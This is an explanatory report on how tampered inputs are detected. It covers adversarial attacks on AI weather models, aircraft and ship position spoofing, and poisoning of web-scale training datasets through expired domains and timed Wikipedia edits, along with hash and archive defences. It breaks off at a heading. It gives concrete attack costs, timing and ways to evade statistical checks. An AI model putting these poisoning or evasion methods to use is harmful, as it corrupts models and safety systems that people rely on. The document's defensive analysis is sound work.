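The paper gives neither the sample size nor the false alarm rate behind its results. But the false alarm rate can't have been higher than 0.2%, because the test flagged only 0.2% of the rain attacks and added noise only makes an alarm more likely. A service might accept a higher rate. At 5%, a service testing two states a day would get one false alarm every ten days, and by a rough calculation the test would catch at least a quarter of the wind and temperature attacks instead of 3%.

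Real conditions would weaken the test. Errors at neighbouring grid points tend to be similar, which reduces the effective number of values. The natural error also changes with the weather and the season. If the service's estimate of σ is wrong by 1%, it cannot detect a rise of 0.08%, however many values it uses.

Imgrund and colleagues conclude that statistical detection is not a viable defence. Slides for a talk on the same study contain a milder claim, "Detection is non-trivial", which is closer to what the results support. The researchers tried only one test, which pools the whole sample and could miss changes that a local test would find.

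Creating a false extreme in wind or temperature takes noise of about 4% of σ at each of 65,160 grid points. If an attacker concentrated the same total variance on 100 points, the added noise there would be about as large as the natural error, which would double the variance at those points. A test of just those 100 points would put T about seven standard deviations above normal, compared with only 0.3 for a test of all 65,160. The defender would have to search many areas and set a stricter threshold for each, but seven standard deviations would still be well above that threshold.

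### Comparing one satellite with the rest

A cross-check would compare one satellite's readings with a state made from all the other observations, whereas the variance test does not compare sources with each other. The cross-check should be more sensitive, because the attacker has to change the satellite's readings by much more than the merged values change.

The merging formula gives an idea of the difference. If a satellite has weight w in the merged value, its residuals against everything else have a variance of σ²/w, where σ is now the error of the state made without it. To add noise of size ε to the merged value, the attacker must add ε/w to the readings. The variance of the residuals then rises by a fraction of

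(ε/w)² ÷ (σ²/w) = (ε²/σ²) / w

So tampering is easier to detect when the satellite has less weight. The table shows how many independent values are needed for the rise to reach three standard deviations, given the noise required to produce a false extreme in wind or temperature.

| Comparison | Rise in variance | Values needed |
|---|---|---|
| Merged state, as in the variance test | 0.16% | 7 million |
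| Satellite with a weight of 20% | 0.8% | 280,000 |
| Satellite with a weight of 5% | 3.2% | 18,000 |
| Satellite with a weight of 1% | 16% | 700 |

Imgrund and colleagues estimate that an average satellite accounts for about 1% of the total observation error. Its weight will be higher in places it has just passed over. A 16% rise would be noticeable even if the service knew the normal spread only to within a few per cent. Screening readings one at a time would still miss it, because the share of readings beyond three standard deviations would rise only from 0.27% to about 0.5%.

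This calculation is idealised, and an attacker who knows about the check could weaken it. For example, they could tamper with the readings from the day the satellite starts operating, so that the false noise becomes part of its normal spread. The short forecast used in merging can also carry the satellite's earlier false readings, so the reference would not be independent of the satellite.

An attacker who sees the genuine readings first can also keep the variance unchanged by choosing changes that slightly offset the natural scatter. For the satellite with a weight of 1%, a correlation of −0.2 between the changes and the normal residuals would be enough. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples* (Smirnov, 2024) studies a related mathematical problem, where an adversary looks at a sample of normally distributed values and shifts some of them by a fixed amount. It derives thresholds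 for the size and number of shifts at which detection becomes impossible.

Mahendran and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's input by comparing it with previous states, and comparing the data at individual stations with the global state and other stations. They accept that some attacks could evade this monitoring, but argue that it still limits what an attacker can do.

### Relations between temperature, pressure and wind

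Physical laws link temperature, pressure and wind, so false values of one may not fit the others. The final version of the GenCast paper, published in October 2025, includes a paragraph on this possibility that is not in the April 2025 preprint. The attack does not enforce these relations, so a check for inconsistencies might reveal it. However, measurement errors cause slight inconsistencies even in untampered data. Tests for unusual weather have a similar problem, since real extreme weather is also unusual.

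The WAAPO attack shows how concentrating changes can make them easier to notice. Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Forecasting Fails* for FourCastNet, an AI model with 20 variables and a finer grid than the one in the GenCast study. They tried to make its next-day forecast resemble the weather expected five days ahead. To make the changes hard to notice, they altered only a few variables, kept to a chosen region, and penalised unrealistic values and abrupt jumps. One version altered only the near-ground temperature, and another altered it only over South America.

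Altering temperature alone strongly changed the forecast. The regional version changed the forecast over South America, but the result did not closely match the intended temperatures. Arif and colleagues suggest that the model dilutes a local change by mixing information from different places.

They support the claim of stealth by comparing the changes with random noise that barely affects FourCastNet's forecasts. Averaged over all 20 variables, the single-variable changes were 0.565 times as large as this noise, and the regional ones were 0.105 times as large. But the single-variable attack changes only temperature, and in that field its changes were about 2.5 times as large as the noise (0.565 × √20). Within the South American region, the regional changes were about twice as large as the noise.

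Arif and colleagues count it as a success that the related variables, such as wind and surface pressure, stayed the same. For a defender, a temperature field that has changed without a matching change in pressure or wind could be a useful clue, though Arif and colleagues did not run a detection test.

The altered forecasts can contain clues too. Froelich and Engelke (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models*, used similar methods on Operational GraphCast, another AI model, to generate examples of severe tropical cyclones for research. They could control the storms' tracks, but temperature and wind varied unrealistically from place to place. This clue may not remain reliable, since they are working on making the storms more realistic.

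### What a real attacker would still need

The GenCast attack changes the merged grid directly, while a real attacker could reach only the observations that go into it. Imgrund and colleagues argue that their noise limit is a cautious estimate of what one satellite could do, but the limit covers only the size of the changes. The experiment didn't test whether a satellite's altered readings would still produce the right pattern of changes after the weather service combined them with other observations.

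Future models may make such an attack easier. Mahendran and colleagues describe an ECMWF project called AI-DOP that forecasts directly from observations, without first merging them into a grid. An attacker with the weights of such a model could calculate directly how to alter the readings.

The attacker also needs the model's weights, but many leading weather models are public. Without the weights, the attacker could try the two methods used against the Swiss load forecasts, but both would be slow. Even 1,000 queries, very few for such an attack, would take 500 days with a model that runs every 12 hours. Imgrund and colleagues expect that training a substitute model from published forecasts would also take a long time, because the attacker can't choose the inputs.

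Weather services also update their forecasts continually, so the attacker would have to tamper with about four updates in a row to keep a false storm in the forecast for two days. If the variance test had an independent 3% chance of catching each tampered update, its chance of catching at least one would be about 11%. The later changes would probably have to be larger, because they would have less time to grow before the target date. But the effects of earlier tampering persist in the merged state, and an attacker could spread smaller changes over a longer period.

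### A physics-based forecast as a second opinion

Imgrund and colleagues argue that it would not be enough for a weather service to run a conventional physics-based model whenever its AI model forecasts extreme weather. If an attacker hides a real storm, the AI model forecasts ordinary weather and nobody runs the physics-based model. If the AI model forecasts a storm that the physics-based model doesn't, the disagreement doesn't prove an attack or an error, because AI models have forecast some extreme events earlier and more accurately than physics-based models.

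The first objection applies only if the service runs the second model on demand. If it runs both every time, forecasters can also look for storms that appear only in the physics-based forecast. ECMWF already has both a physics-based model, IFS, and an AI model, AIFS. Running both gives up much of the saving in computing time that makes AI models attractive.

The second objection is harder to answer, but it matters less for very extreme false forecasts. At the once-a-century threshold in the GenCast study, 1,000 cities would have only about ten real extremes a year for each variable, so forecasters could investigate every such forecast by hand. A hidden or displaced storm is harder to detect, because even models with untampered inputs often disagree about a storm's path and strength. If an attacker moved the forecast landfall by no more than this normal disagreement, the change would not stand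 out.

The two models also start from much the same observations, so the second forecast is not independent reference data. It can still help if the two models respond differently to the same false input. The attacker tailors the false input to one model's weights, so it may have much less effect on a model built on physical equations.

Mahendran and colleagues argue that attacks on physics-based models are unfeasible because they would be too costly and slow to calculate. This may be too confident, because weather services already use adjoint models to calculate how such models respond to small changes in their input, as part of merging observations.

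Mahendran and colleagues also suggest using several AI models, since the attacker would then have to find changes that mislead all or most of them. The GenCast experiment does not test this idea, because all five forecasts came from the same model. Models trained on the same historical data might share weaknesses.

Another option is to repeat the forecast without each satellite's data in turn. If leaving out one satellite makes a storm appear or disappear, forecasters know which readings to examine, so the method can reveal hidden storms as well as false ones. The AI forecast takes under ten minutes on a single computer, but the service would also have to redo the merging about 100 times, once for each satellite. Some alarms would be false, since a real storm over the open ocean may show up clearly only in data from the one satellite that has just passed over it.

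## False aircraft and ship positions

Aircraft and ships mostly report their own positions, whereas weather satellites observe places that other satellites also observe. An airliner calculates its position from satellite navigation signals, usually GPS, and broadcasts it about twice a second through a radio system called ADS-B. Ships broadcast theirs through AIS, a system originally meant to prevent collisions. Traffic displays and anomaly detection software use both kinds of broadcast, but neither system requires senders to prove where they are.

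ADS-B messages are neither encrypted nor signed. Anyone with a $20 receiver can pick them up, from up to 700 km away in good conditions, and cheap radio equipment can transmit false ones. More than 1,000 volunteers run receivers for the OpenSky Network, which collects the messages for research. The receivers' records can also serve as reference data for checking an aircraft's stated position, because a signal sent from there should reach certain receivers at certain times.

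Position data can be wrong in three ways, and each needs a different reference.

| Problem | Possible cause | Useful reference |
|---|---|---|
| A real aircraft or ship appears in the wrong place | False GPS signals, or a crew that broadcasts false coordinates | A second measurement of its position, from signal timing or an image |
| A real aircraft or ship does not appear | Jamming, or a crew that switches off the transmitter | Radar or images, which don't depend on a broadcast |
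| An invented aircraft or ship appears | False radio messages, or false records sent to the database | Nearby receivers that heard nothing, or an image of empty water |

A ship that broadcasts a false position can appear in tracking data where it isn't and be missing from where it is. According to Scientific American, a tanker broadcast a position off Guyana in late October 2025, before its seizure, while satellite images showed it near Venezuela.

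### Timing the signal

Radio travels about 300 metres in a microsecond (a millionth of a second). Suppose receivers A and B are 100 km apart, and an aircraft broadcasts a position 40 km from A and 80 km from B. Its signal should travel 40 km farther to reach B, arriving 133 microseconds after it reaches A. If the aircraft is actually 50 km from A and 75 km from B, which can be about 10 km from the stated position, the extra distance is 25 km and the gap is only 83 microseconds. The 50-microsecond discrepancy is about a thousand times the timing precision of the Radarcape, one of the better receivers that volunteers use.

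The check has to use differences in arrival time between receivers because ADS-B messages don't include the time of transmission. With four or more receivers, the transmitter's position can be calculated from these differences alone, a method called multilateration. *Improving Aircraft Localization* (2022) describes a competition in which 72 teams tried this on data from volunteers. They located aircraft to within 25 metres when GPS synchronised all the receivers' clocks, and 78 metres when most clocks were unsynchronised. *TDOA based ADS-B validation using a Particle Filter and Statistical Hypothesis testing* says that air traffic services commonly have their own timing system that could check ADS-B.

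In 2018 Kai Jansen and colleagues presented Crowd-GPS-Sec, which uses OpenSky data to detect GPS spoofing, the transmission of false satellite signals that make a receiver calculate the wrong position. The system uses the timing of aircraft messages to calculate each aircraft's position independently of GPS. It also analyses the messages' content, because one set of false signals makes every GPS receiver that picks it up calculate nearly the same position, so aircraft that are far apart may report the same place. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's announcement, *Protecting aircraft and drones from cyber-attacks*, says the system detects an attack within two seconds and locates the attacker to within 150 metres in less than 15 minutes. The announcement gives no false alarm rate, which makes the two-second detection time hard to judge.

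Baege, Schaller and colleagues, in *Scaling the Timing-Based Detection of Anomalies in Real-World Aircraft Trajectories*, ran a timing check on eight months of real OpenSky data, from July 2022 to February 2023. For each message that two receivers both picked up, they calculated

residual = (t_A − t_B) − (d_A − d_B) / c

Here t_A and t_B are the arrival times on the two receivers' clocks, d_A and d_B are the distances from the stated position to the receivers, and c is the speed of light. A constant error in either clock shifts every residual equally, so the researchers measured how much the residual varies during a flight and ignored its average.

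If the stated positions are right, the residual (the difference between the measured and expected gaps in arrival time at the two receivers) hardly varies. If someone transmits a false flight from one spot, the measured gap stays constant while the expected gap changes as the invented aircraft moves, so the residual varies. The check does not detect this if the false path runs along the line through both receivers without passing between them, because the expected gap is then constant too. A third receiver away from that line would expose the attack.

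Baege and colleagues found no clear evidence of widespread malicious spoofing, but they found many faults, including receivers whose recorded locations were wrong and two aircraft over central Europe that used the same identification code. To measure detection rates, they altered 1% of the flight tracks from parts of February 2023 to imitate attacks.

The check caught 81% of false flights transmitted from one spot, and 97% of those with more than 1,000 messages. These rates exclude about a tenth of the altered tracks because too few receivers had picked them up. Counting them as misses lowers the 81% to 73%. The check also flagged 154 of nearly 200,000 unaltered tracks, or about 17 a day, though some of the flagged tracks had real faults.

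GPS spoofing was harder to detect. When the simulated attacker turned an aircraft 20 degrees off course while its broadcasts showed it flying straight ahead, the check caught only 48% of cases. The timing errors are smaller than for a stationary transmitter, and a receiver whose recorded location is slightly wrong produces a similar pattern. The researchers also had to set high thresholds to keep enough imperfect receivers in the study, so subtle attacks could have gone undetected during the eight months, even though no clear ones were found.

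### Receivers as witnesses

In *Trust the Crowd*, Jansen, Niu and colleagues (2021) recorded which of 729 receivers picked up each of 132.9 million messages over Europe on 15 February 2020, but did not use timing. They divided the area into squares about 10 km wide and trained a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, to recognise which combinations of receivers usually pick up messages from each square. Fixed rules would not work, because a receiver misses between 10% and 75% of messages even when nobody interferes.

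Before this step, simpler checks look for impossible values, sudden jumps, and positions that don't fit the aircraft's reported speed and direction. The last check consistently detected the simulated GPS spoofing. In practice, it would work only if the attack left the reported speed and direction unchanged, and many aircraft also get those from GPS.

The researchers simulated GPS spoofing by rotating the stated path of real flights by 1 to 45 degrees. The table shows the receiver check's results with scores averaged over ten minutes. The last column is calculated assuming straight flight at 800 km/h.

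| Change of direction | Detected within an hour | Median delay | Error in position by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 76% | 38 minutes | 9 km |
| 2° | 91% | 25 minutes | 12 km |
| 5° | 96% | 15 minutes | 18 km |
| 10° | 98% | 11 minutes | 26 km |
| 20° | 99% | 9 minutes | 41 km |
| 45° | 99% | 7 minutes | 74 km |

In much of the world's airspace, controllers keep about 9 km between aircraft at the same height, so most of these alarms would come too late to prevent a dangerous approach. The check also cannot distinguish two positions in the same square, so an attacker who moved the stated position by 3 km and held it there would probably pass.

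The reported false alarm rate is zero only because the researchers set the threshold at the lowest score among the 1,000 untampered flights they tested. A new untampered flight has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring below that threshold. At that rate, the roughly 22,000 tracks a day in Baege and colleagues' data would produce about 22 false alarms a day, close to the number their timing check produced.

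The detection rates for a 20-degree diversion, 99% and 48%, are not directly comparable. Jansen and colleagues trained their model on simulated attacks of the same kind and used every type of receiver, while Baege and colleagues used only Radarcape receivers and had to tolerate faulty data.

Jansen and colleagues also simulated false ADS-B messages that reached one, several or all of the receivers in an area, and attackers who controlled volunteer receivers. The scores dropped almost as soon as the false messages began, and they reported detection rates above 95% for every form of ADS-B spoofing. Attackers did best when their messages reached several receivers but not all of them.

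An invented aircraft can be exposed because honest receivers pick up no messages from it. If three honest receivers each miss 75% of messages, and their misses are independent, all three will miss a single message 42% of the time but ten in a row only about once in 5,600 attempts. A hill that blocks all three would break the independence assumption, which is one reason to learn the usual reception pattern separately for each square.

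The model can usually identify the type of attack too. Half an hour after the start, it correctly labelled 79% of the GPS spoofing cases (at 20 degrees) and 85% of the false ADS-B tracks. The distinction matters to a controller, who has to warn the pilots of a spoofed aircraft but can ignore an invented one.

The method needs at least three honest receivers that cover the stated position. On the day of the study, 63% of Europe's area had coverage from at least three of the network's receivers, and 31% had coverage from at least ten. A repeat with data from two days later, when it rained, gave similar results.

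### False warships and silent fishing boats

The best-known false ship tracks are of naval vessels. Pinko (2021), in *Digital manipulation of locations of military ships became routine over the last year*, reports more than 100 cases since August 2020. Wired's *Phantom Warships Are Courting Chaos in Conflict Zones* (2021) opens with one of them, a false track of the British aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth. According to KENW (2021), another false track showed an American warship passing through the Kerch Strait, which Russia had closed to foreign warships that spring.

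Bjorn Bergman, an analyst at the environmental monitoring group SkyTruth, started with false AIS tracks of Swedish navy ships near Karlskrona and found the same pattern in the tracks of nearly 100 American and European naval vessels. According to The National Interest's *Dozens of NATO Warship Positions Near Russia Being Faked, But Why?*, he used public photographs, satellite images and statements from navies to confirm false positions for 15 ships from seven countries. The other cases are only suspected, because they rest on the shared pattern, which is weaker evidence than a photograph of the ship somewhere else.

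Pinko adds that all the false data came from shore-based receivers. Instead of transmitting it by radio, someone may have fed it directly into the network that collects AIS messages. In either case, a photograph of the warship in port shows that the track is false.

Satellite photographs can identify a ship, but they require daylight and a clear sky. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, but most radar images show a ship only as an unidentified bright spot. Nautilus' *How Illegal Fishing Ships Hide* describes how Bergman compared images from the European radar satellite Sentinel-1 with AIS data to find the true positions of oil tankers. He then automated the comparison, and the program flagged similar cases elsewhere, including a trawler off Mauritania.

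To compare ships' broadcasts with a satellite image, a program estimates where each ship should have been when the satellite passed and looks for a bright spot there. If there is none, this suggests that the position is false or the ship is invented. A spot that matches no broadcast suggests a ship that is not transmitting or is broadcasting a position somewhere else. Matches are less certain when messages are infrequent. A ship moving at 12 knots covers 22 km in an hour, so if its last message is an hour old, the search area may contain several other ships.

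Global Fishing Watch's *Study reveals 75 percent of the world's industrial fishing vessels are hidden* summarises a much larger comparison, which used machine learning to find ships in satellite images and checked them against public tracking systems. About 75% of industrial fishing vessels and more than 25% of transport and energy vessel activity did not appear in those systems. Much of the untracked fishing was around Africa and South Asia.

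A fishing vessel can be among the three-quarters missing from AIS data without trying to hide. Global Fishing Watch's *Scientific study fuses multiple data sources to advance global understanding of vessel identity and behavior* explains that no global rule requires every fishing vessel to broadcast AIS, and that satellites receive the signals better in some regions than in others. But a program trained only on AIS data would learn from the minority of fishing vessels that broadcast.

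The evidence of intent is stronger for ships that broadcast a false position. Global Fishing Watch used satellite images and the ships' own AIS data to identify four tankers that did this in the Black Sea between January and May 2023, probably to hide visits to Russian ports.

Satellite images often arrive too late to affect what happens at sea. Nautilus reports that radar coverage consists of about two passes a week and includes only ships longer than about 65 feet (20 metres). If the passes are evenly spaced, a tanker that reports a false position during a one-day port visit has about a 2 in 7 chance of appearing in an image of the port. That may be enough to catch a tanker that returns every month, but images this infrequent can't be used to warn another ship of a collision.

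### Volunteers who send false data

Anyone can join a volunteer network, so an attacker can corrupt the reference by joining and sending false data. Strohmeier, Smith and colleagues (2017) developed a trust model for OpenSky to defend against compromised receivers, along with checks on the content and physical characteristics of the signals.

Baege and colleagues calculate how much the timing residual varies for each pair of receivers on each flight, then exclude a receiver if the median for all its pairs is too high. They judge each flight by the median of the remaining pairs. A few bad receivers can't move a median far, but the method assumes that fewer than half of the pairs observing a flight include a malicious receiver.

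An attacker needs only about 29% of the receivers, not half, to break the assumption. If ten honest receivers observe a flight, they form 45 pairs. Adding four malicious receivers raises the total to 91 pairs, and 46 of those, just over half, include at least one malicious receiver.

The timing check is also weak against an aircraft that exists only in the data of malicious receivers. Honest receivers never detected it, so they form no pairs, and the malicious ones can send arrival times that agree perfectly. Baege and colleagues assume this case does not occur. The 2021 method handles it better because it counts the receivers that detected nothing. In simulations with as many malicious receivers as honest ones, the false flights were still distinguishable. The two methods could therefore compensate for each other's weaknesses, and Baege and colleagues suggest combining them.

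Jansen and colleagues' model can still learn from poisoned data. The researchers checked the training day's messages for irregularities, found none, and treated every message as normal. If an attacker's receivers had already sent false flights that day, the model would have learned to accept them. The researchers propose retraining regularly so that the model adapts as receivers join and leave, but this would also give an attacker more opportunities to poison the training data.

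Another defence is to keep the receivers' locations secret. An attacker who knew them could aim a separate antenna at each receiver and imitate the normal pattern, and Jansen and colleagues accept that their system would then fail. Several precisely timed transmitters near the receivers could also deceive the timing check, so Baege and colleagues consider only attackers with a single transmitter. *Universal Spoofing of Real-World Aircraft Multilateration* (Senn, Tresoldi and colleagues, 2025) studies how to deceive the multilateration systems in use today.

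### Oceans and conflict zones

Volunteers install their receivers on land, mostly where people can safely run a hobby radio. The open sea has none, and new receivers near the coast would extend coverage only a few hundred kilometres out.

Receivers on the Iridium communication satellites, run by the aircraft tracking company Aireon, can fill part of this gap. Aireon's *GPS interference and spoofing in the Baltics* (2024) describes a planned service that calculates an aircraft's position from the times at which several satellites receive its signal. The service needs only the aircraft's identification code from that signal, so it can also track an aircraft whose GPS has stopped working. The satellites' position and timing are accurate to hundreds of nanoseconds, and a radio signal travels about 30 metres in 100 nanoseconds. A false position 10 km away should be easy to detect if enough satellites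 receive the aircraft's signal at once.

Satellite images of sea traffic can become unavailable when people most need them. Wired's *Spoofed Tankers Are Flooding the Strait of Hormuz* reports that US satellite firms announced in April that they would limit high-resolution images of the region. Analysts turned to other suppliers and combined camera images, radar and detections of ships' radio signals. As with the American embassy monitors, users of the reference data could not control whether its owner kept supplying it.

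### Mapping navigation interference

According to Baege and colleagues, satellite navigation spoofing against commercial aircraft was first publicly confirmed in 2023, after incidents in the Middle East. In April 2026, Aireon's *GNSS Spoofing Detection in Aviation using ADS-B Data* described an unprecedented rise in such incidents over the previous two years. Aireon sells data for detecting them, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

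Public aircraft data can show where interference occurs. Each aircraft broadcasts its position along with a Navigation Integrity Category (NIC), a number that indicates how far wrong the position could be. *How to Detect GPS Spoofing Using Commercial Flight Data*, by the developer moonligh7er, describes plotting reports with a NIC of 6 or below on a map, where a cluster marks the affected area, with a NIC of 0 taken as confirmation of interference.

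A cluster of inaccurate aircraft positions is stronger evidence of jamming than any single report. Baege and colleagues found one aircraft whose positions were mostly wrong, as they might be under jamming, but concluded that its equipment was defective because the errors continued across wide areas for a long time. Faulty equipment is a poor explanation if many aircraft lose accuracy when they enter the same area and regain it when they leave.

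Finding the transmitter takes more work. An aircraft at 35,000 feet has a direct line to ground transmitters up to roughly 400 km away, so a single report leaves a large area to search. Reports from many aircraft at different heights and places can narrow the search. Schäfer, Sõeruer and colleagues worked with Estonia's air navigation service and radio regulator to develop a method for locating GPS jammers from ADS-B data, described in *Jammer on the Horizon*.

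These maps are better at showing jamming than spoofing. Jamming blocks the satellite signals, and the aircraft's receiver usually detects the loss. A spoofed receiver may calculate a false position from signals that seem good, and the aircraft may then broadcast that position with a high NIC. Mapping those cases requires the timing or reception checks, but the most accurate volunteer receivers set their clocks by GPS, so a spoofing signal that reaches them on the ground could disturb the reference data as well as the aircraft's position.

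## Web pages that change after a training dataset is compiled

Volunteer receivers can compare an aircraft's stated position with their own measurements within minutes. But a developer may download a web page years after someone selected it for a training dataset, and the page may have changed since then.

Many large datasets for training image models list the web addresses of images instead of including the images. LAION-5B, for example, has about five billion addresses, each with a caption. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and republishing other people's pictures raises copyright and privacy problems, so developers download the images from the original websites. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on such lists and another on datasets made from Wikipedia.

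### Buying expired domains

A domain name expires unless its owner renews it. If the owner of a small photography site stops paying, anyone can buy the name and put new images at the old addresses. A developer who later downloads a dataset that lists those addresses gets the new owner's images, paired with the old captions. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning.

They looked up every domain in ten datasets, checked which expired ones were for sale, and ranked those by the number of images per dollar. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The table gives their results for six datasets, including one that came out after the first version of the paper.

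| Dataset | Release | Images on expired domains | Minimum share for sale at $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 0.09% | 0.01% |

The paper's text gives a range of 0.02% to 0.79% for the share of a dataset that $1,000 would buy, apparently from an earlier count in 2022. Older lists tend to have more expired domains, but new ones are also vulnerable. On the day COYO-700M came out, $1,000 would already have bought 0.1% of it, because domains had expired during the nearly one year it took to compile the list.

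The attack affects only people who download the images after the attacker buys the expired domains. To find out how many people still download them, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset, answered every request with an error message and logged the visitors. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

They also tested the effect on a private copy of LAION-400M. The buyer of a domain can't change the captions, so they chose images whose existing captions suited the attack and whose domains cost at most $1,000 in total. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made a model mislabel a chosen picture as intended in 60% of cases.

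### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Wikipedia does not let crawlers collect its live pages for training data. Instead, it publishes snapshots, which are copies of the whole encyclopedia. When Carlini and colleagues studied these snapshots, Wikipedia made one of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. If someone inserts false text just before an article is copied, the text stays in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor removes it from the live page minutes later. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

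The attacker has to know when the program will reach the article. A snapshot takes nearly a day, and the program goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so the previous snapshot gives a good estimate:

copying time ≈ start of this snapshot + (copying time in the last snapshot − start of the last snapshot)

If the program reached an article five hours into the last snapshot, it will probably do so again in the next one. These predictions were usually right to within about 30 minutes. From 18 months of edit records, the researchers also estimated that about 32% of the edits that editors undo stay up for more than an hour. They combined this estimate with the timing predictions, allowed for edits that come too late, and conservatively calculated that 6.5% of malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would get into the snapshot. In other languages the figure ranged from 0.95%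 to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

The researchers did not test this attack on the live Wikipedia site because they considered that unethical. Limits on how fast one person can edit, and bans on vandals, would make a large attack much less successful. Its effect would also depend on how much of the training data comes from Wikipedia. Wikipedia makes up about 1.5% of the Pile, a text collection for language models, so false text in 6.5% of Wikipedia articles would affect about 0.1% of the collection. More than 75% of the training words for BERT, an older language model, came from Wikipedia, so the same attack would affect about 5% of its training data.

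### Comparing hashes

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. With the common SHA-256 method, the code has 256 bits, and changing one bit of the file changes about half of them. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code. To protect a list of image addresses, the compiler calculates the hash of each image and publishes it beside the image's address. After downloading an image, the developer's program recalculates the hash and discards the image if the two hashes differ.

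The reference data is a hash of the compiler's original copy of the page, and the threshold is zero, so any difference fails the check. An adaptive attacker can't pass by making only a small change, whereas someone who warms a thermometer by half a degree can pass a check that tolerates small differences.

Comparing images with their original hashes produces a very high false alarm rate. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of Conceptual Captions 3M from 2018, about 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a developer who discarded every mismatch would keep a third of the original dataset. The other 1.8 million images still online, or 62%, had changed, probably almost all for harmless reasons, such as a website resizing or recompressing its pictures. When the researchers searched the larger domains for any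 that had changed both owner and images, they found one, and its new owner was only showing advertisements.

A perceptual hash gives similar codes to images that look alike, so it tolerates resizing. The COYO-700M dataset includes such codes. But this tolerance also helps an attacker, because a poisoned image only needs a code close enough to the original's. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes attacks in which altered images avoid a match and others in which harmless images trigger one. Calculating a longer code from finer detail may help, but it takes more computing and storage.

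Both kinds of hash work only if the attacker cannot change the published hashes. Someone who can edit the list can replace an image's hash along with its address. Stokes, England and Kane (2021), in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, proposed that a dataset's creator sign a file containing the dataset's hashes and record the file in a public ledger. The system also covers the training software and the finished model. It assumes that the ledger, the service and the authorities that vouch for the signatures are all secure.

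### Adoption since 2023

After Carlini and colleagues warned them, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M and three parts of LAION-5B, added SHA-256 hashes of the images. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

Developers do not always check published hashes. FaceScrub and PubFig already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one verified them. Three large datasets released in 2023, after the warning, had no hashes. Some smaller projects go further. For example, *ScatSpotter* (2024), a collection of photographs for training dog-waste detectors, is available under an identifier calculated from its contents, so an altered copy has a different identifier.

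In its May 2025 guidance, the NSA recommends that dataset compilers publish a hash for every item and that developers discard any downloaded item that doesn't match its hash. Compilers should also periodically download the items on their lists again and remove or flag any that have changed. Before every training run, developers should check the certificate of the database that holds their data, and stop the run if the check fails.

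None of this solves the problem for raw web crawls, which supply much of the text for language models. A crawler collects whatever it finds, so there is no approved original to hash. The NSA advises organisations that can't vet crawled data not to use it until a system for establishing trust exists. Few developers of large language models could follow that advice, since they need more text than anyone could vet. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, September 2026) still described the quality and origin of such text as difficult to audit.

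### Poison in the reference copy

Like any provenance check, a hash does not test whether a page is true. If someone plants material on a page before its hash is recorded, the planted version will match the hash at every later download. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested such material, using posts in public discussions that favoured one answer over another. When these posts made up 0.001% of the training text, a small model preferred the favoured answer in 58.3% of cases, up from 55.3%. Later training to follow instructions removed part of the effect, and more of it in larger models.

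In the Wikipedia attack, the snapshot containing the attacker's false text becomes the reference copy, so everyone who downloads it gets a matching hash. If a developer checked the corrected article against that hash, it would fail.

The protection therefore has to come before the snapshot is final. Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors take about 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, so a false edit made at a random time would have roughly a 10% chance of being on the page when the program copies it. An attacker with many accounts could raise that chance by restoring the text each time editors remove it.

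They also suggested holding the snapshot for a day and applying any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Of the edits that editors eventually undo, they undo about 50% within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day instead of five minutes would leave a fifth as many of these edits in the snapshot. The NSA recommends both measures but warns that they depend on editors noticing the false text. In May 2025, it still described Wikipedia's snapshots as happening at known times.

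### Comparing archived versions

Developers can also compare copies of a page from several dates. Suppose a false sentence appears in an article's snapshot of 1 June, but not in the versions of 31 May or 20 June. The snapshot stands out because the earlier and later versions agree. Wikipedia records every edit and its time, so comparing versions of its articles needs no separate archive.

The pattern is different when someone buys a domain, because the image changes once and stays changed. Carlini and colleagues looked for this pattern in LAION-400M by comparing the original release of November 2021 with their own downloads from April and August 2022. By August, 183 million of the 408 million images had changed noticeably, and 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains had at least one changed image. Because so many images change harmlessly, a changed image is almost no evidence of an attack.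 They therefore also looked for domains that had changed owner. They inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious.

Finding no malicious domains is reassuring about large attacks but less so about small ones. If the 3,000 domains had been picked purely at random, this result would rule out a malicious share above 0.1% with 95% confidence, but a share just below that would still be about 4,000 domains.

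| Tampering | Hash from compilation | Copies from several dates |
|---|---|---|
| A new owner replaces an image after compilation | Mismatch | Lasting change, with a change of owner |
| A vandal edits an article before the snapshot and an editor soon undoes it | Match | False text in one copy only |
| Someone plants false text before the first copy and nobody removes it | Match | No difference |

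Old copies of a page all come from the same website, so they aren't independent of its owner. To detect the attack in the last row, a developer needs evidence from outside the site, such as an independent source of facts to check the text's claims against.

### The 250-document study

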